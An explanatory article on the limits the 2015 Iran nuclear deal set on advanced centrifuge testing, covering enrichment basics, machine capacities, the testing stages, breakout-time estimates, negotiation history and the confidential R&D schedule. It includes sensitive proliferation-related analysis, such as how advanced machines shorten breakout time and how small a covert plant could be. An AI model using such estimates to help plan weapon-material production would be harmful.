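# Limits on Advanced Centrifuge Testing and Development in the Iran Nuclear Deal

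## Uranium centrifuges, how they improve, and the 2015 deal

Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), usually known as the Iran nuclear deal, on 14 July 2015 with six powers (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the other parties agreed to lift sanctions in return. The best-known limits restricted how many centrifuges Iran could run to enrich uranium, how much enriched uranium it could keep, and how far it could enrich it. But Iran was already working on centrifuges that could do several times the work of its standard model, and a cap on the number of machines becomes less effective as the machines improve. The negotiators therefore also set less well-known limits on which new models Iran could test, how many it could test together, and when each stage of testing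 could start.

The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, and Iran began to breach its limits in 2019. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and UN sanctions returned on 28 September 2025. *An Obituary for the JCPOA* (Tabaar, 2025) gives that date as the deal's effective end. Three weeks later, Iran declared all the restrictions terminated (The National, *Iran confirms end of nuclear deal and says its restrictions are considered*, 2025). In November 2026, Iran had still not let inspectors back into the bombed plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

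### Enrichment, centrifuges and cascades

Mined uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the same element whose atoms differ slightly in weight. Only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily and releases energy. Almost all the rest is the heavier uranium-238. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. Reactor fuel typically contains 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and weapon-grade uranium is usually defined as 90 percent. The two isotopes react chemically in almost the same way, so a plant has to separate them by their small difference in weight.

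A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins a gaseous uranium compound at high speed. The heavier molecules move to the wall and the lighter ones collect near the centre, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in its *Backgrounder on Uranium Enrichment*. Two streams come out, one with a slightly higher proportion of uranium-235 than the original gas and one with a slightly lower proportion.

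Because each centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, a single machine cannot deliver a useful level of enrichment and a useful flow at the same time, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. Plants therefore pipe centrifuges together into a cascade. Stages in series raise the enrichment, with each stage passing its richer stream forward and returning its poorer stream to the stage before. Machines in parallel within a stage raise the flow. The number of stages depends on how well each machine separates the isotopes and on the enrichment level the operator wants.

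The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, as The Iran Primer's explainer *Iran’s Centrifuges* stresses. This is why diplomats spent years arguing about the number and type of centrifuges in a programme that Iran has always called peaceful.

### Measuring a machine's work

The industry measures enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU) and rates a centrifuge's capacity in SWU per year. Kilograms of product are a poor basis for comparing plants because producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 5 percent takes far less effort than producing a kilogram enriched to 90 percent. Ignoring losses, a hundred machines of 5 SWU per year do as much work as five hundred machines of 1 SWU per year, so a limit on the number of machines does not cap a plant's total capacity unless the capacity of each machine is also limited.

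The deal allowed Iran a plant with a capacity of about 5,000 SWU a year. A commercial plant that a consortium once proposed for Louisiana, mentioned in the NRC's *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Facility Licensing*, would have had a capacity of 1.5 million SWU a year, about three hundred times as much. Fuelling a power reactor for a year takes much more separative work than making the material for one bomb, so a plant far too small to matter commercially can still be large enough to worry neighbouring countries.

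The length and speed of a centrifuge's rotor, the part that spins, largely determine how much uranium it can enrich. Longer and faster rotors enrich more but are harder to keep running. According to The Iran Primer, taller and faster machines need exacting design to keep them from tearing themselves apart. A model that runs for years may therefore suit a plant better than a less reliable one with a higher rated capacity.

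Iran's standard centrifuge, the IR-1, is based on a design supplied by the network of Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan. The term "advanced centrifuge" commonly refers to any Iranian model more capable than the IR-1. Iranian officials classify the IR-2m as second-generation, the IR-6 as third-generation and the IR-8 as fourth-generation. The IR-4 is closely related to the IR-2m.

One set of capacity figures comes from Iranian officials and media. Much of a second set comes from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that analysed Iran's confidential enrichment plan in *Iran’s Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016). The Institute relied largely on unnamed officials it called knowledgeable, so its figures are informed, but outsiders cannot check them against the raw measurements.

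| Model | Iranian claim, from The Iran Primer (SWU per year) | Outside figure, from the Institute for Science and International Security in 2016 (SWU per year) |
|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | 2 to 3 at first | 0.9 to 1.0 in operation |
| IR-2m | about 5 | 3.7 in production cascades |
| IR-4 | about 5 | 3.8 in production cascades |
| IR-6 | 10 | 6.8 achieved in tests; 8.1 in theory; 6.5 estimated for a production cascade |
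| IR-8 | 20 to 24 | 16.2 in theory only; about 13 estimated for a production cascade |

Iran's claims are well above the outside figures, but the gap may be due more to different units than to exaggeration. Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025), a survey of the models and their numbers, suggests that Iranian officials may count separative work by the weight of the uranium compound, while most analysts count by the weight of the uranium alone. The first method gives a number 1.47 times as high. Dividing the claim of 10 for the IR-6 by 1.47 gives 6.8, which the Institute reported as achieved. Dividing the claim of 24 for the IR-8 gives 16.3, close to the Institute's theoretical 16.2. Units don't fully explain the gap for the IR-1, whose claimed 2 to 3 SWU converts to between 1.4 and 2, still about twice the 0.8 that Iran Watch calculates from output data in inspectors' reports.

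Centrifuges also produce less in practice than in theory, partly because machines in a large cascade each produce less than they would alone. In 2016 the Institute estimated that output in a production cascade was about 80 percent of the theoretical value. Its 2021 report, *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran’s Advanced Centrifuges*, gave lower estimates of 3.67 SWU for the IR-2m, 3.3 for the IR-4 and about 5.25 for the IR-6, and warned that breakages could reduce the real averages further. The IR-6 estimate is roughly 65 percent of the machine's theoretical output. Any calculation with these models has an uncertainty of about a fifth. The uncertainty is much larger for the IR-8, which had not yet enriched any uranium when the Institute made its 2016 estimate.

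### From a computer model to a plant

A new centrifuge goes through a series of tests before anyone would build a plant that uses it. The deal's rules on research follow these steps, allowing some and delaying or forbidding others.

Centrifuge development begins with computer modelling. Engineers simulate a design to estimate its theoretical output, which is usually higher than the real machine achieves. Simulation requires no workshop and produces no equipment for inspectors to count, but it cannot show whether a real rotor, with its small flaws, will survive at operating speed.

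In mechanical testing, staff spin a prototype without uranium to see whether it reaches its intended speed and keeps running. A machine can do well on this test and still be a poor centrifuge, because the test doesn't measure how well it separates uranium isotopes.

Next, operators feed uranium gas into a single machine. They can then compare the two streams that come out and check the machine's measured capacity against its theoretical capacity. They can learn from the product without keeping it. The Institute for Science and International Security noted that Iran's test machines did enrich uranium under the deal, and that Iran measured the result before mixing the streams back together into natural uranium.

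In a small cascade, each machine's feed comes from the output of others, so a disturbance in one place spreads to the rest. This problem does not arise in a single-machine test, where the operator controls the feed. Iran's confidential plan for the IR-8 called for testing a single machine with uranium, then three, then roughly ten, then roughly twenty, with about the same time for each step. In its 2021 survey, the Institute for Science and International Security identified the move from one machine to a few as the critical step in Iran's work on advanced models, even though it adds the fewest machines.

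The groups of ten and twenty are what the deal called intermediate cascades, although its public text gave no number. They are more useful than single machines partly because they reveal failures sooner. If, for illustration, one machine in a hundred failed each month, a group of ten would run for ten months on average before the first failure, and engineers could hardly tell whether the design was reliable or they had been lucky. A group of twenty would run for five months on average. A cascade of 164 would have a failure or two every month, and within half a year its operators would have a fair idea of the failure rate and of which parts tend to break.

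In larger cascades, a centrifuge that crashes can also damage the ones around it, which specialists call fratricide. Running a single machine alone cannot reveal this danger. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of February 2025 IAEA Iran Verification Report* raised the risk when Iran announced a single cascade of 1,152 IR-6 machines, and called the plan a sign of either confidence or overconfidence that Iran could keep one crash from spreading.

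A full-cascade test is the first to use the unit that a plant repeats, which in Iran is usually about 150 to 170 machines. The IR-8 would have needed fewer, and the confidential plan foresaw a cascade of up to 84. The test measures the average output per machine in production conditions, which is the figure planners want most, and also tries out the surrounding equipment. Civilian companies take the same step. In 2004 the American firm USEC obtained a licence for a facility it called a Lead Cascade. According to the NRC, its purpose was to provide reliability information on a small group of machines and their auxiliary systems as a commercial plant would use them. It ran from August 2006 to February 2016. USEC received a licence for the commercial plant in April 2007, but no major construction had taken place by the end of 2020.

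Only running many cascades for years in a production plant shows whether a factory can make thousands of rotors of consistent quality and replace them as fast as they wear out. The IR-1 never became reliable in this sense. It broke down so regularly that the deal based a production limit on its failures. Once Iran's spares ran low, it could resume making IR-1s at a rate up to the "average monthly crash rate".

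A state in a hurry can move through the sequence of tests faster. The Iran Primer records that Iran began testing IR-1 cascades of 10 and 20 machines in February 2006, started enriching with a cascade of 164 two months later, and had 18 cascades in production by late 2007. Iran was working from a design that others had already developed, and it accepted a poor machine in order to move quickly. A state that skips a test finds out only later, in the plant, what the test would have shown.

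### Breakout time

The negotiators measured how dangerous a plant was by its breakout time, the estimated time needed to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. The enrichment limits as a whole aimed for a breakout time of one year. According to US officials cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, Iran would have needed two to three months before the deal, and its compliance raised that to one year.

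The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* lists the factors in an estimate of breakout time as the types of centrifuge, their efficiency and configuration, and the size and enrichment level of the starting uranium stock. The cap on centrifuges could not have produced a one-year breakout time without the 300-kilogram limit on the stock of low-enriched uranium, which had stood at about 10,000 kilograms. A country that starts with a large stock of partly enriched uranium has already done much of the enrichment work.

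The estimate also covers only the time needed to accumulate enough uranium gas for one bomb, according to *Appendix D* of the Arms Control Association's guide to the deal. Turning the gas into metal, making the other components and fitting the result to a missile would take at least several more months. The association adds that a country would be very unlikely to break its commitments for a single untested bomb. Iran Watch instead defines breakout as the time needed to fuel a small arsenal.

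A more serious objection to breakout time is that it assumes Iran would use its declared plants, where inspectors would almost certainly notice. The Congressional Research Service thought that Iran would probably use secret plants instead, and the Arms Control Association attributes the same view to US intelligence. Better centrifuges would help there too, since a secret plant would need fewer machines and could be smaller and easier to hide. The Iran Primer describes a hypothetical secret site twice the size of a professional ice-hockey rink. Starting from natural uranium, it could produce enough enriched uranium for one weapon in about four months with IR-2m machines, or in two and a half months with IR-6 machines.

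### Why a cap on numbers needs a limit on quality

The deal's central limit allowed Iran to enrich uranium with at most 5,060 centrifuges for ten years. Iran had about 19,000 when the negotiations ended. If all 5,060 are IR-1s, each with a capacity of 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year, their total capacity is between 4,550 and 5,060 SWU a year. If the deal had limited only the number of centrifuges, Iran could have replaced every IR-1 with an IR-6 and still complied. The total capacity would then have been almost 33,000 SWU a year at the Institute's 2016 estimate of 6.5 SWU per machine in a cascade, or more than 26,000 at its later, lower estimate of 5.25.

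If breakout time falls in proportion as enrichment capacity rises, a sixfold or sevenfold increase in capacity would cut it from twelve months to about two. The Institute for Science and International Security used this scaling in its own projections but conceded that it may understate breakout time. Even so, Iran would have been roughly back to the two or three months from which the negotiations started, with nearly three quarters fewer centrifuges.

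Fewer than 800 IR-6 machines would match the capacity of all 5,060 IR-1s, and they would fit into five cascades instead of thirty. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that in November 2021, after Iran had stopped observing the limits, its roughly 2,100 advanced centrifuges had about 48 percent more capacity than its 6,290 installed IR-1s.

The negotiators saw the problem and limited both the number and the model of centrifuges. *Annex I*, the deal's nuclear annex, available on the website of the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), allows "no more than 5060 IR-1 centrifuge machines in no more than 30 cascades". As long as Iran complied, it could not replace these with better machines.

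The deal also restricted the testing of better machines, for two reasons. The first is that the cap on production was due to expire. *Parsing the Iran Deal* (Perkovich, Hibbs and colleagues, 2015) listed among the deal's drawbacks that Iran could then deploy more powerful centrifuges, including any it had developed while the deal was in force. A country that had spent ten years perfecting the IR-8 would be in a much stronger position when the cap lifted than one that had barely begun. The second reason is that Iran might leave early or cheat. The twelve-month estimate assumed that Iran would not bring back the roughly one thousand IR-2m machines it had put into storage under the deal. These were second-generation centrifuges, already tested and stored at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. If Iran did bring them back, which the Institute for Science and International Security considered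 likely in a breakout, the time fell to seven months.

### The bodies that ran the deal

Most of the deal's time limits ran from 16 January 2016, known as Implementation Day. In the deal's text, "year 8" or "year 10" means the eighth or tenth year counted from that date, not from July 2015, when the deal was concluded.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked organisation that inspects nuclear sites around the world, monitored Iran's compliance with the limits. Its inspectors could enter the relevant buildings at Natanz daily on request, including the Pilot Fuel Enrichment Plant, the smaller of the two plants there and the only place where Iran could test centrifuges with uranium. The agency also had to confirm once a year that the nature, scope and scale of Iran's enrichment research matched the long-term R&D plan that Iran had submitted to it in confidence.

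The Joint Commission, on which each of the seven states and the European Union had one seat, handled questions about what the rules meant and whether to allow an exception. Complaints also went there first. If the commission failed to settle a dispute within fifteen days, a party could take it to the foreign ministers for another fifteen, and a party that was still dissatisfied could go to the UN Security Council. Sanctions would then return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so any permanent member could bring them back alone by vetoing that vote. Perkovich and colleagues saw real leverage in this, but noted Iran's warning that it would treat returning sanctions as grounds to stop complying. The threat was much better suited to a gross violation than to a dispute over whether Iran was running a few too many test machines.

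The Joint Commission also controlled which new centrifuge models could enter testing. Iran could keep designing centrifuges on computers, both in its nuclear organisation and at its universities. For the first ten years, however, it had to give the commission a full presentation and get its approval before building a prototype of a new type for mechanical testing.

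## What Iran could test in the first ten years

The rule on new prototypes is the last of Annex I's twelve paragraphs on centrifuge research. Iran and the six powers took about twenty months to agree on those paragraphs, starting from an interim deal that allowed most of Iran's existing research to continue.

### How the parties reached the research terms

Between 2006 and 2013, Iran worked on advanced centrifuges in breach of UN Security Council resolutions, according to Iran Watch's *2015 Report on Adherence to and Compliance With Arms Control* (2015), which reproduces part of a US government review. The powers could therefore regard any research a deal allowed as a concession to Iran, while Iran could regard any halt to research as a concession to them.

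Iran and the six powers (the E3/EU+3) concluded the interim *Joint Plan of Action* (E3/EU+3 and Iran, 2013) on 24 November 2013. It was to run for six months, but the parties extended it to the end of June 2015. At the main Natanz plant, Iran agreed not to install more centrifuges, not to feed uranium gas into idle machines, and to replace existing machines only with others of the same type. On research, Iran agreed only to continue its "current enrichment R&D practices", which did not aim to accumulate enriched uranium. The final deal kept the condition about accumulation almost unchanged.

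US officials said in January 2014 that Iran had already tested five centrifuge models with uranium at Natanz: the IR-1, IR-2m, IR-4, IR-5 and IR-6. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Interim nuclear deal allows Iran to continue centrifuge research*, the officials had wanted the interim deal to stop new installations, to keep Iran from learning how to enrich on an industrial scale. David Albright, a former UN inspector who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, expected the deal to have little effect on research. He thought it might delay models not yet fed uranium gas, but that Iran could keep testing the others and would probably also work at other sites, some of them undisclosed. He wanted much stricter limits in the final agreement. Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, had just declared that Iran would accept no obstacles to its "scientific progress".

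That August, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Centrifuge Research and Development Limitations on Iran* (2014) proposed that Iran work only on machines comparable to the IR-2m for as long as the deal lasted. "Comparable" could be defined as having a theoretical maximum output of no more than 6.8 SWU per year. That limit would have excluded the IR-6, with a theoretical maximum of 8.1, and the IR-8, with 16.2.

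The Institute argued that better machines made little economic sense for Iran, which could not compete with Russia or the European enrichment company Urenco for decades, if ever. It was more worried about secret plants. Iran had claimed that an IR-8 could do 16 times the work of an IR-1. If so, 1,125 IR-8s could replace the 18,000 or so IR-1s that Iran then had, and the plant and the workshops that supplied it would be far easier to hide. Albright added in later testimony that a strong research programme could let Iran expand quickly if a deal collapsed.

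The proposal also limited the size of test cascades relative to production cascades. Iran had usually tested about 20 IR-1s together, or about 11 or 12 percent of the 164 to 174 in a production cascade. The Institute wanted a similar ratio for the advanced models. A fixed number would have been looser for better machines. Twenty IR-8s are much closer to a working production unit than twenty IR-1s, because better machines may need fewer stages, and so fewer centrifuges, to make a full cascade.

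In *Next Steps to Achieve a Comprehensive Deal*, presented to the US Senate in December, Albright (2014) proposed a simpler rule that would limit each test cascade to a few tens of machines for twenty years. He also advised against using a plant's total output as a limit. Iran had offered to keep the same number of centrifuges but run them more slowly and feed them less uranium, changes it could have reversed in a day. Western negotiators rejected the offer. The research terms they eventually accepted specify the models and numbers of machines, which inspectors can check much more easily than output.

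The parties still disagreed about centrifuge research when their foreign ministers met in Lausanne, Switzerland, in late March 2015 to settle the outline of the deal. Germany's foreign minister, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, called the question of research limits problematic, according to PBS's *Iran nuclear talks reach crunch time*. PBS's *Negotiators work on crux of Iran nuclear deal* listed among the open issues a demand by the United States and its partners that Iran not improve its centrifuges' performance. On the eighth day of talks, Radio Zamaneh's *Nuclear talks continue over two unsolved issues* reported that only the lifting of sanctions and research on new centrifuges remained unsettled.

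Zarif and the EU's foreign policy chief, Federica Mogherini, announced the result on 2 April. Their *Joint Statement* (Mogherini and Zarif, 2015) covered centrifuge research in one sentence, which said that the research would follow a scope and schedule the parties had agreed. The White House's more detailed *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* stated that, for at least ten years, Iran would not use its IR-2, IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 or IR-8 machines to produce enriched uranium, and would do only limited research with its advanced centrifuges. The limits on research and enrichment were meant to keep breakout time at a year or more for that decade.

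Zarif did not endorse the American summary when he spoke in Tehran the next day. *Iran, P5+1 Agree on Framework Deal* (Davenport, 2015) notes that he instead stressed that Iran would continue testing advanced centrifuges. (The P5+1 are the six powers.) In a closed session of parliament, Zarif and Iran's nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, reportedly went further and promised that uranium gas would go into the newest centrifuges as soon as the deal took effect, according to the Iranian news agency Fars, cited by the British research group BICOM. A French summary of the framework, described second-hand in the online magazine The Tower, allowed research to continue on the IR-4, IR-5, IR-6 and IR-8 but not enrichment with them.

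These accounts are more compatible than they seem, because the final deal contains both the production ban that the White House emphasised and the permission to test that Zarif emphasised. However, the two Iranian officials had promised too much about the newest model, the IR-8. Under the R&D plan, a year of mechanical tests came before any uranium went into an IR-8.

The deal was more lenient than Albright's proposals about models and duration. Iran could test both the IR-6 and the IR-8 with uranium, and most of the research limits lasted ten years instead of twenty. The deal came closer to his proposals on the size of test cascades. During the ten years, Iran could test at most thirty machines of a model in one group, which fits Albright's "few tens". But thirty is well above the Institute's original ratio of 11 or 12 percent of a full cascade. Iran planned full cascades of up to 150 IR-6s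 and up to 84 IR-8s, so that ratio would have allowed about 17 IR-6s and nine or ten IR-8s. Thirty machines are 20 percent of the full IR-6 cascade and 36 percent of the full IR-8 cascade.

### Models and numbers

Most of the other research rules depend on a sentence in paragraph 32 of Annex I, which is on the EEAS website. It allowed Iran to build or test, with or without uranium, "only those gas centrifuges specified in this ...". Because the deal listed permitted models rather than forbidden ones, building or testing any other machine was a breach, even if the negotiators had not thought of that machine, and nobody had to establish what Iran meant to do with it.

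Iran could do mechanical tests on seven advanced models and tests with uranium on four of them.

| Model | Mechanical testing | Testing with uranium, first ten years |
|---|---|---|
| IR-2m | Up to two single machines | None after Implementation Day; Iran had to remove its 164-machine cascade |
| IR-4 | Up to two single machines | One machine and a cascade of up to 10; Iran had to remove its 164-machine cascade |
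| IR-5 | Up to two single machines | One machine |
| IR-6 | Up to two single machines | Single machines and intermediate cascades; up to 30 machines from July 2024 |
| IR-6s | Up to two single machines | None |
| IR-7 | Up to two single machines | None |
| IR-8 | Up to two single machines | Single machines, then small and intermediate cascades; up to 30 machines from July 2024 |
| Any new model | Only with the Joint Commission's approval | None |

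The deal restricted the IR-2m more than any other advanced model, although Iran had developed it the furthest. About a thousand IR-2m centrifuges were in the main plant at Natanz, and another 164 formed a test cascade in the pilot plant. The deal let Iran finish its tests on that cascade, and on an IR-4 cascade of the same size, until 30 November 2015 or Implementation Day (16 January 2016), whichever came later. Iran then had to move the 328 machines from both cascades into a hall of the main plant, where the IAEA would monitor them continuously.

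By that time Iran had run both models for several years, including in full cascades, and it kept that experience when it gave up the cascades. The loss mattered more for future work because, without a full cascade of any advanced model, Iran could not take the IR-6 or the IR-8 to the last stage of testing before a production plant.

Iran kept a small IR-4 programme for the whole ten years. The model had not worked well, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, which helps explain why Iran wanted to keep testing it. The IR-5 and IR-7 seem to have been more experimental, and the IR-6s is a smaller version of the IR-6. Giving up uranium tests on the IR-6s and IR-7 probably mattered little to Iran, which was counting on the IR-8 for the period after year 10, with the IR-6 as a backup.

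Restricting centrifuges by model name leaves engineers free to improve a model without renaming it. The Institute found nothing in the public text or the confidential plan that stopped Iran from making the IR-4 spin faster and so enrich more. Any gains would also have helped with the closely related IR-2m, which Iran could no longer test with uranium. The Institute expected such work to require better materials and equipment from abroad, some of which Iran could import only with approval under the deal.

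Annex I required the parties to agree by Implementation Day on a template for describing the eight Iranian centrifuge models, with definitions. The precision of those definitions determined how much Iran could change an IR-4 before it counted as a new, forbidden model.

### Keeping research from becoming production

Even a research programme of this size could have added to Iran's enrichment capacity. Based on the Institute's 2016 estimates for machines in production cascades, thirty IR-8s, thirty IR-6s and ten IR-4s would together provide about 620 SWU a year, roughly an eighth of the most that 5,060 IR-1s could provide. The deal prevented this by requiring Iran to do its research without accumulating enriched uranium, and it specified how to do so for the IR-6 and IR-8 cascades.

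Operators of a production cascade collect the enriched and depleted streams in separate containers, but the pipes in the test cascades had to recombine the streams before collection, so that only natural uranium reached a container. Iran had to weld these pipes, and the IAEA had to verify that nobody could draw off either stream separately. To collect enriched uranium, Iran would have had to cut into the pipes in a building that inspectors could enter every day.

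Iran had mixed the streams in its test cascades before the deal, so the rule made an existing practice mandatory. Iran's engineers lost very little information by mixing the streams, since they could measure them first. The rule was therefore easy for Iran to accept, but it did nothing to slow the improvement of the centrifuges, which only the limits on models, numbers and dates could do.

The deal restricted where Iran could test centrifuges as well as which ones. For fifteen years, Iran could test centrifuges with uranium only at the pilot plant. It could run mechanical tests only there or at the Tehran Research Centre. The limit on mechanical testing filled a gap in ordinary inspections, which concentrate on nuclear material, because a workshop where staff spin empty centrifuges has no such material. In 2014, the Institute had asked for Iran to declare every centrifuge research site, including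 those without nuclear material. Under the deal, a centrifuge on a test stand at any third site would have been a violation even if it had never contained uranium.

For fifteen years, Iran also could not do any enrichment research or keep any nuclear material at Fordow, the plant near Qom that it had first built in secret. It could still have up to 1,044 IR-1s in one wing. Iran and Russia were to convert two cascades of these to make stable isotopes, which are non-radioactive forms of other elements with uses in medicine and industry. This work could use no more than 348 centrifuges, all of them IR-1s, so it would not have given Iran any experience with better models.

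At the pilot plant, the deal dictated the layout of six numbered lines of equipment:

- On line 1, Iran could keep a full cascade of IR-1s, but only after removing the rotors and injecting epoxy resin into the pipes.
- Lines 2 and 3 could continue to serve single machines and small and intermediate cascades.
- Iran was to rebuild lines 4 and 5 in the same way, removing or changing pipework that suited full cascades.
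- Iran had to strip line 6 of its cascade pipework and leave the space empty until its research required it.

These changes made the limit on numbers physically harder to exceed. To test a full cascade of IR-6s, Iran would have had to bring in more than a hundred extra machines and refit a line for them, all in view of the inspectors. However, the rebuilt lines 4 and 5 did give Iran room for the larger test groups planned for later years.

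For ten years, Annex I limited Iran's isotope separation research and production to gas centrifuges. It excluded lasers, electromagnetic separation, gaseous diffusion, chemical exchange and any similar process. Without this rule, Iran might have turned to one of these methods, which the limits on centrifuges did not cover. Lasers were a concern. According to Iran Watch, Iran gave the IAEA further clarification of its work on laser enrichment during the interim deal, and in November 2014 it agreed to forgo all forms of enrichment other than centrifuges while the talks continued.

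Iran might also have got round the limits at Natanz by testing an IR-8 cascade in a friendly country or learning from that country's own machines. For fifteen years, therefore, it needed the Joint Commission's approval before working with any other country or foreign organisation on enrichment, including research.

### New designs

Paragraph 43 left simulation unrestricted but required the Joint Commission's approval for prototypes. This distinction was practical because inspectors can count rotors and visit test stands, while a ban on simulation would have required them to monitor computers at Iran's nuclear organisation and its universities. Such a ban would have been unenforceable, so it would have added little security and led to many accusations.

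The drawback of the rule was that Iran could spend ten years refining designs on computers and start building them when it expired in January 2026. Those designs would still have had to pass mechanical tests, and then tests with uranium, before they could affect breakout time. The IR-8 had been in mechanical testing for three years before it received any uranium, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran tests new-generation centrifuge under JCPOA*.

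The Joint Commission had great freedom in deciding whether to approve a prototype. Annex I gave it no criteria for judging a proposal and no deadline, so it could have left a proposal undecided if it disliked the design. By contrast, the commission was to aim to finish its review of the redesigned Arak research reactor within three months, and Iran could start the dispute process if it took longer. Annex I also did not specify a vote on prototypes, although it let five of the commission's eight members decide what advice to give when Iran and the IAEA could not agree on access to a suspicious site.

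Even with approval for a new centrifuge model, Iran could only have tested it without uranium. Annex I limited uranium testing to the same four models for ten years and provided no way to add a fifth. In practice, this made the IR-8 the most advanced centrifuge Iran could test with uranium before 2026.

### The calendar for the IR-6 and IR-8

The public text gives little more than the start and end of the testing schedule for the IR-6 and IR-8. Iran was to move from single machines to larger groups "in a logical sequence" and could start testing up to thirty machines of each model one and a half years before the end of year 10. The confidential R&D plan sets out the steps in between. The Associated Press obtained the plan in 2016, and the Institute for Science and International Security then quoted it at length.

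The plan gave Iran eight and a half years, from 16 January 2016 to mid-July 2024, to work up to roughly 20 machines of each model. Iran was to test roughly 10 IR-6 machines for about half that period and then roughly 20 for the rest, so the increase would have come around mid-April 2020.

The IR-8 started at an earlier stage of testing because Iran had not yet tested it with uranium. The first year was for mechanical tests on single machines. The next seven and a half years were for four stages of testing with uranium, of roughly equal length, or about 22.5 months each. The table combines the two schedules.

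| Period | IR-6 machines tested together | IR-8 machines tested together |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to January 2017 | Roughly 10 | Single machines, without uranium |
| January 2017 to late November 2018 | Roughly 10 | 1 |
| December 2018 to April 2020 | Roughly 10 | 3 |
| April to October 2020 | Roughly 20 | 3 |
| October 2020 to August 2022 | Roughly 20 | Roughly 10 |
| September 2022 to July 2024 | Roughly 20 | Roughly 20 |
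| July 2024 to January 2026 | Up to 30 | Up to 30 |

The dates are approximate because the plan describes the stages as only approximately equal. They also differ from some published dates. The Institute put the start of year 10 in early 2026, but the tenth year after Implementation Day began in January 2025 and ended in January 2026. The word "roughly" also made the permitted numbers of machines imprecise, and the parties later argued over whether Iran could have 33 IR-6 machines.

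Iran kept closely to the first date for the IR-8. The machine's year of mechanical tests was due to end on 16 January 2017, and on 28 January Iran's nuclear organisation announced that it had put uranium gas into it. A spokesman said this was on schedule and not a reaction to any particular event, World Nuclear News reported.

The plan's testing schedule was very slow by Iran's own standards. In 2006, Iran went from testing the IR-1 in groups of 10 and 20 to testing a full cascade in two months. For the IR-6, the plan required Iran to wait more than four years between testing groups of 10 and groups of 20, and did not allow a full cascade in the first ten years.

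The schedule allowed Iran about 172 machine-years of operating experience with the IR-6, from running ten machines for four and a quarter years, twenty for another four and a quarter, and then thirty for a year and a half. A full cascade of 150 could accumulate as much in 14 months. For the IR-8, the stages with uranium allowed about 109 machine-years, which a full cascade of 84 could match in less than 16 months. These totals leave out the tests on single IR-6s and assume that no machine ever stopped.

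Running time matters most for measuring how often centrifuges fail, and the schedule greatly limited what Iran could learn about this. At the end of the ten years, Iran would have known less about the IR-6's reliability than it could have learned by the spring of 2017 from running one full cascade.

The schedule hindered Iran less in finding design flaws. Many problems show up as soon as a few machines share the same pipes. Iran could take that step with the IR-8 in December 2018 and had already taken it with the IR-6 before the deal. The Institute wrote in 2016 that the research limits were intended to slow Iran but also let it make progress in key areas. If Iran had followed the schedule and the tests had gone well, it would have reached 2026 with two designs that worked in groups of thirty but little evidence of how reliably they would run in a plant.

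Iran began to breach the deal's limits in 2019, before the ten years were up. At that point, it was due to be testing the IR-6 in groups of roughly ten and the IR-8 in groups of three.

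## The long-term plan for years 8 to 13

Annex I capped Iran's production plant at 5,060 IR-1 machines for ten years, and it limited the stock of enriched uranium and the enrichment level for fifteen. The public text included almost no detail on how many centrifuges, or which models, Iran could run between years ten and fifteen. Those details were in the R&D plan, a confidential document that also set the testing schedule for the IR-6 and IR-8.

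### Whether the plan bound Iran

According to the Institute for Science and International Security, Iran submitted the plan as its own but had negotiated the contents with the United States, and all six powers approved them. The IAEA (2016) confirmed on Implementation Day that Iran had submitted the plan. It was to form part of Iran's first declaration under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

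Paragraph 52 of the deal's Annex I, on the EEAS website, committed Iran to "abide by its voluntary commitments" in the plan. A footnote let the IAEA share the plan's contents with the members of the Joint Commission.

The word "voluntary" left room to argue about whether the plan bound Iran. Chin and Lincy (2017), in *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*, called the plan "neither restrictive nor binding". An Iranian lawmaker told the Financial Tribune, an Iranian newspaper, that the IAEA had received it for information only and had no power to approve it. The lawmaker was right about approval, since paragraph 52 asked the agency only to check Iran's activities against the plan. Chin and Lincy's reading is harder to defend, because the deal's main text, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, describes the measures on both sides as voluntary, and a word that freed Iran from its plan would also have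 freed the other parties from their promises.

A more serious weakness was that paragraph 52 contained no procedure for changing the plan. The Institute feared that Iran would revise it on its own and install advanced centrifuges sooner. It expected the six powers to object but could not tell what they could do about it. They could have complained to the Joint Commission and then to the UN Security Council, but the Council's role was also temporary. *Resolution 2231* (2015), to which the deal was an annex, was to terminate on 18 October 2025. By Annex I's count, that was three months before year 11, when the main expansion would start. Unless the Council adopted something new, by then Iran would no longer face the threat of UN sanctions returning.

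Paragraph 63 of Annex I repeated the plan's production limits for the IR-6 and IR-8, so those limits were public from the start. The limits on the number of IR-2m and IR-4 machines in years 11 to 13 appeared only in the plan.

### The leak of July 2016

The Associated Press revealed the document's contents on 18 July 2016, in a report that The Christian Science Monitor ran as *Iran deal add-on will relax nuclear restrictions after Year 10, report says* (2016). A diplomat with long experience of Iran's programme had supplied the document, and a second diplomat who had the same text confirmed it was genuine. Two weeks later the Institute, which had also seen a copy, published the wording section by section.

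The US government objected to the word "secret". State Department spokesman Mark Toner (2016) told reporters that the six powers, the IAEA and Congress had all known about the plan, but conceded that its contents were new to the public. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Is There a New Secret Side Deal With Iran?* (2016) similarly pointed out that the deal had always openly required Iran to submit such a plan. That is true, but readers of the public text in 2015 could learn only that a plan existed, not how many machines it allowed.

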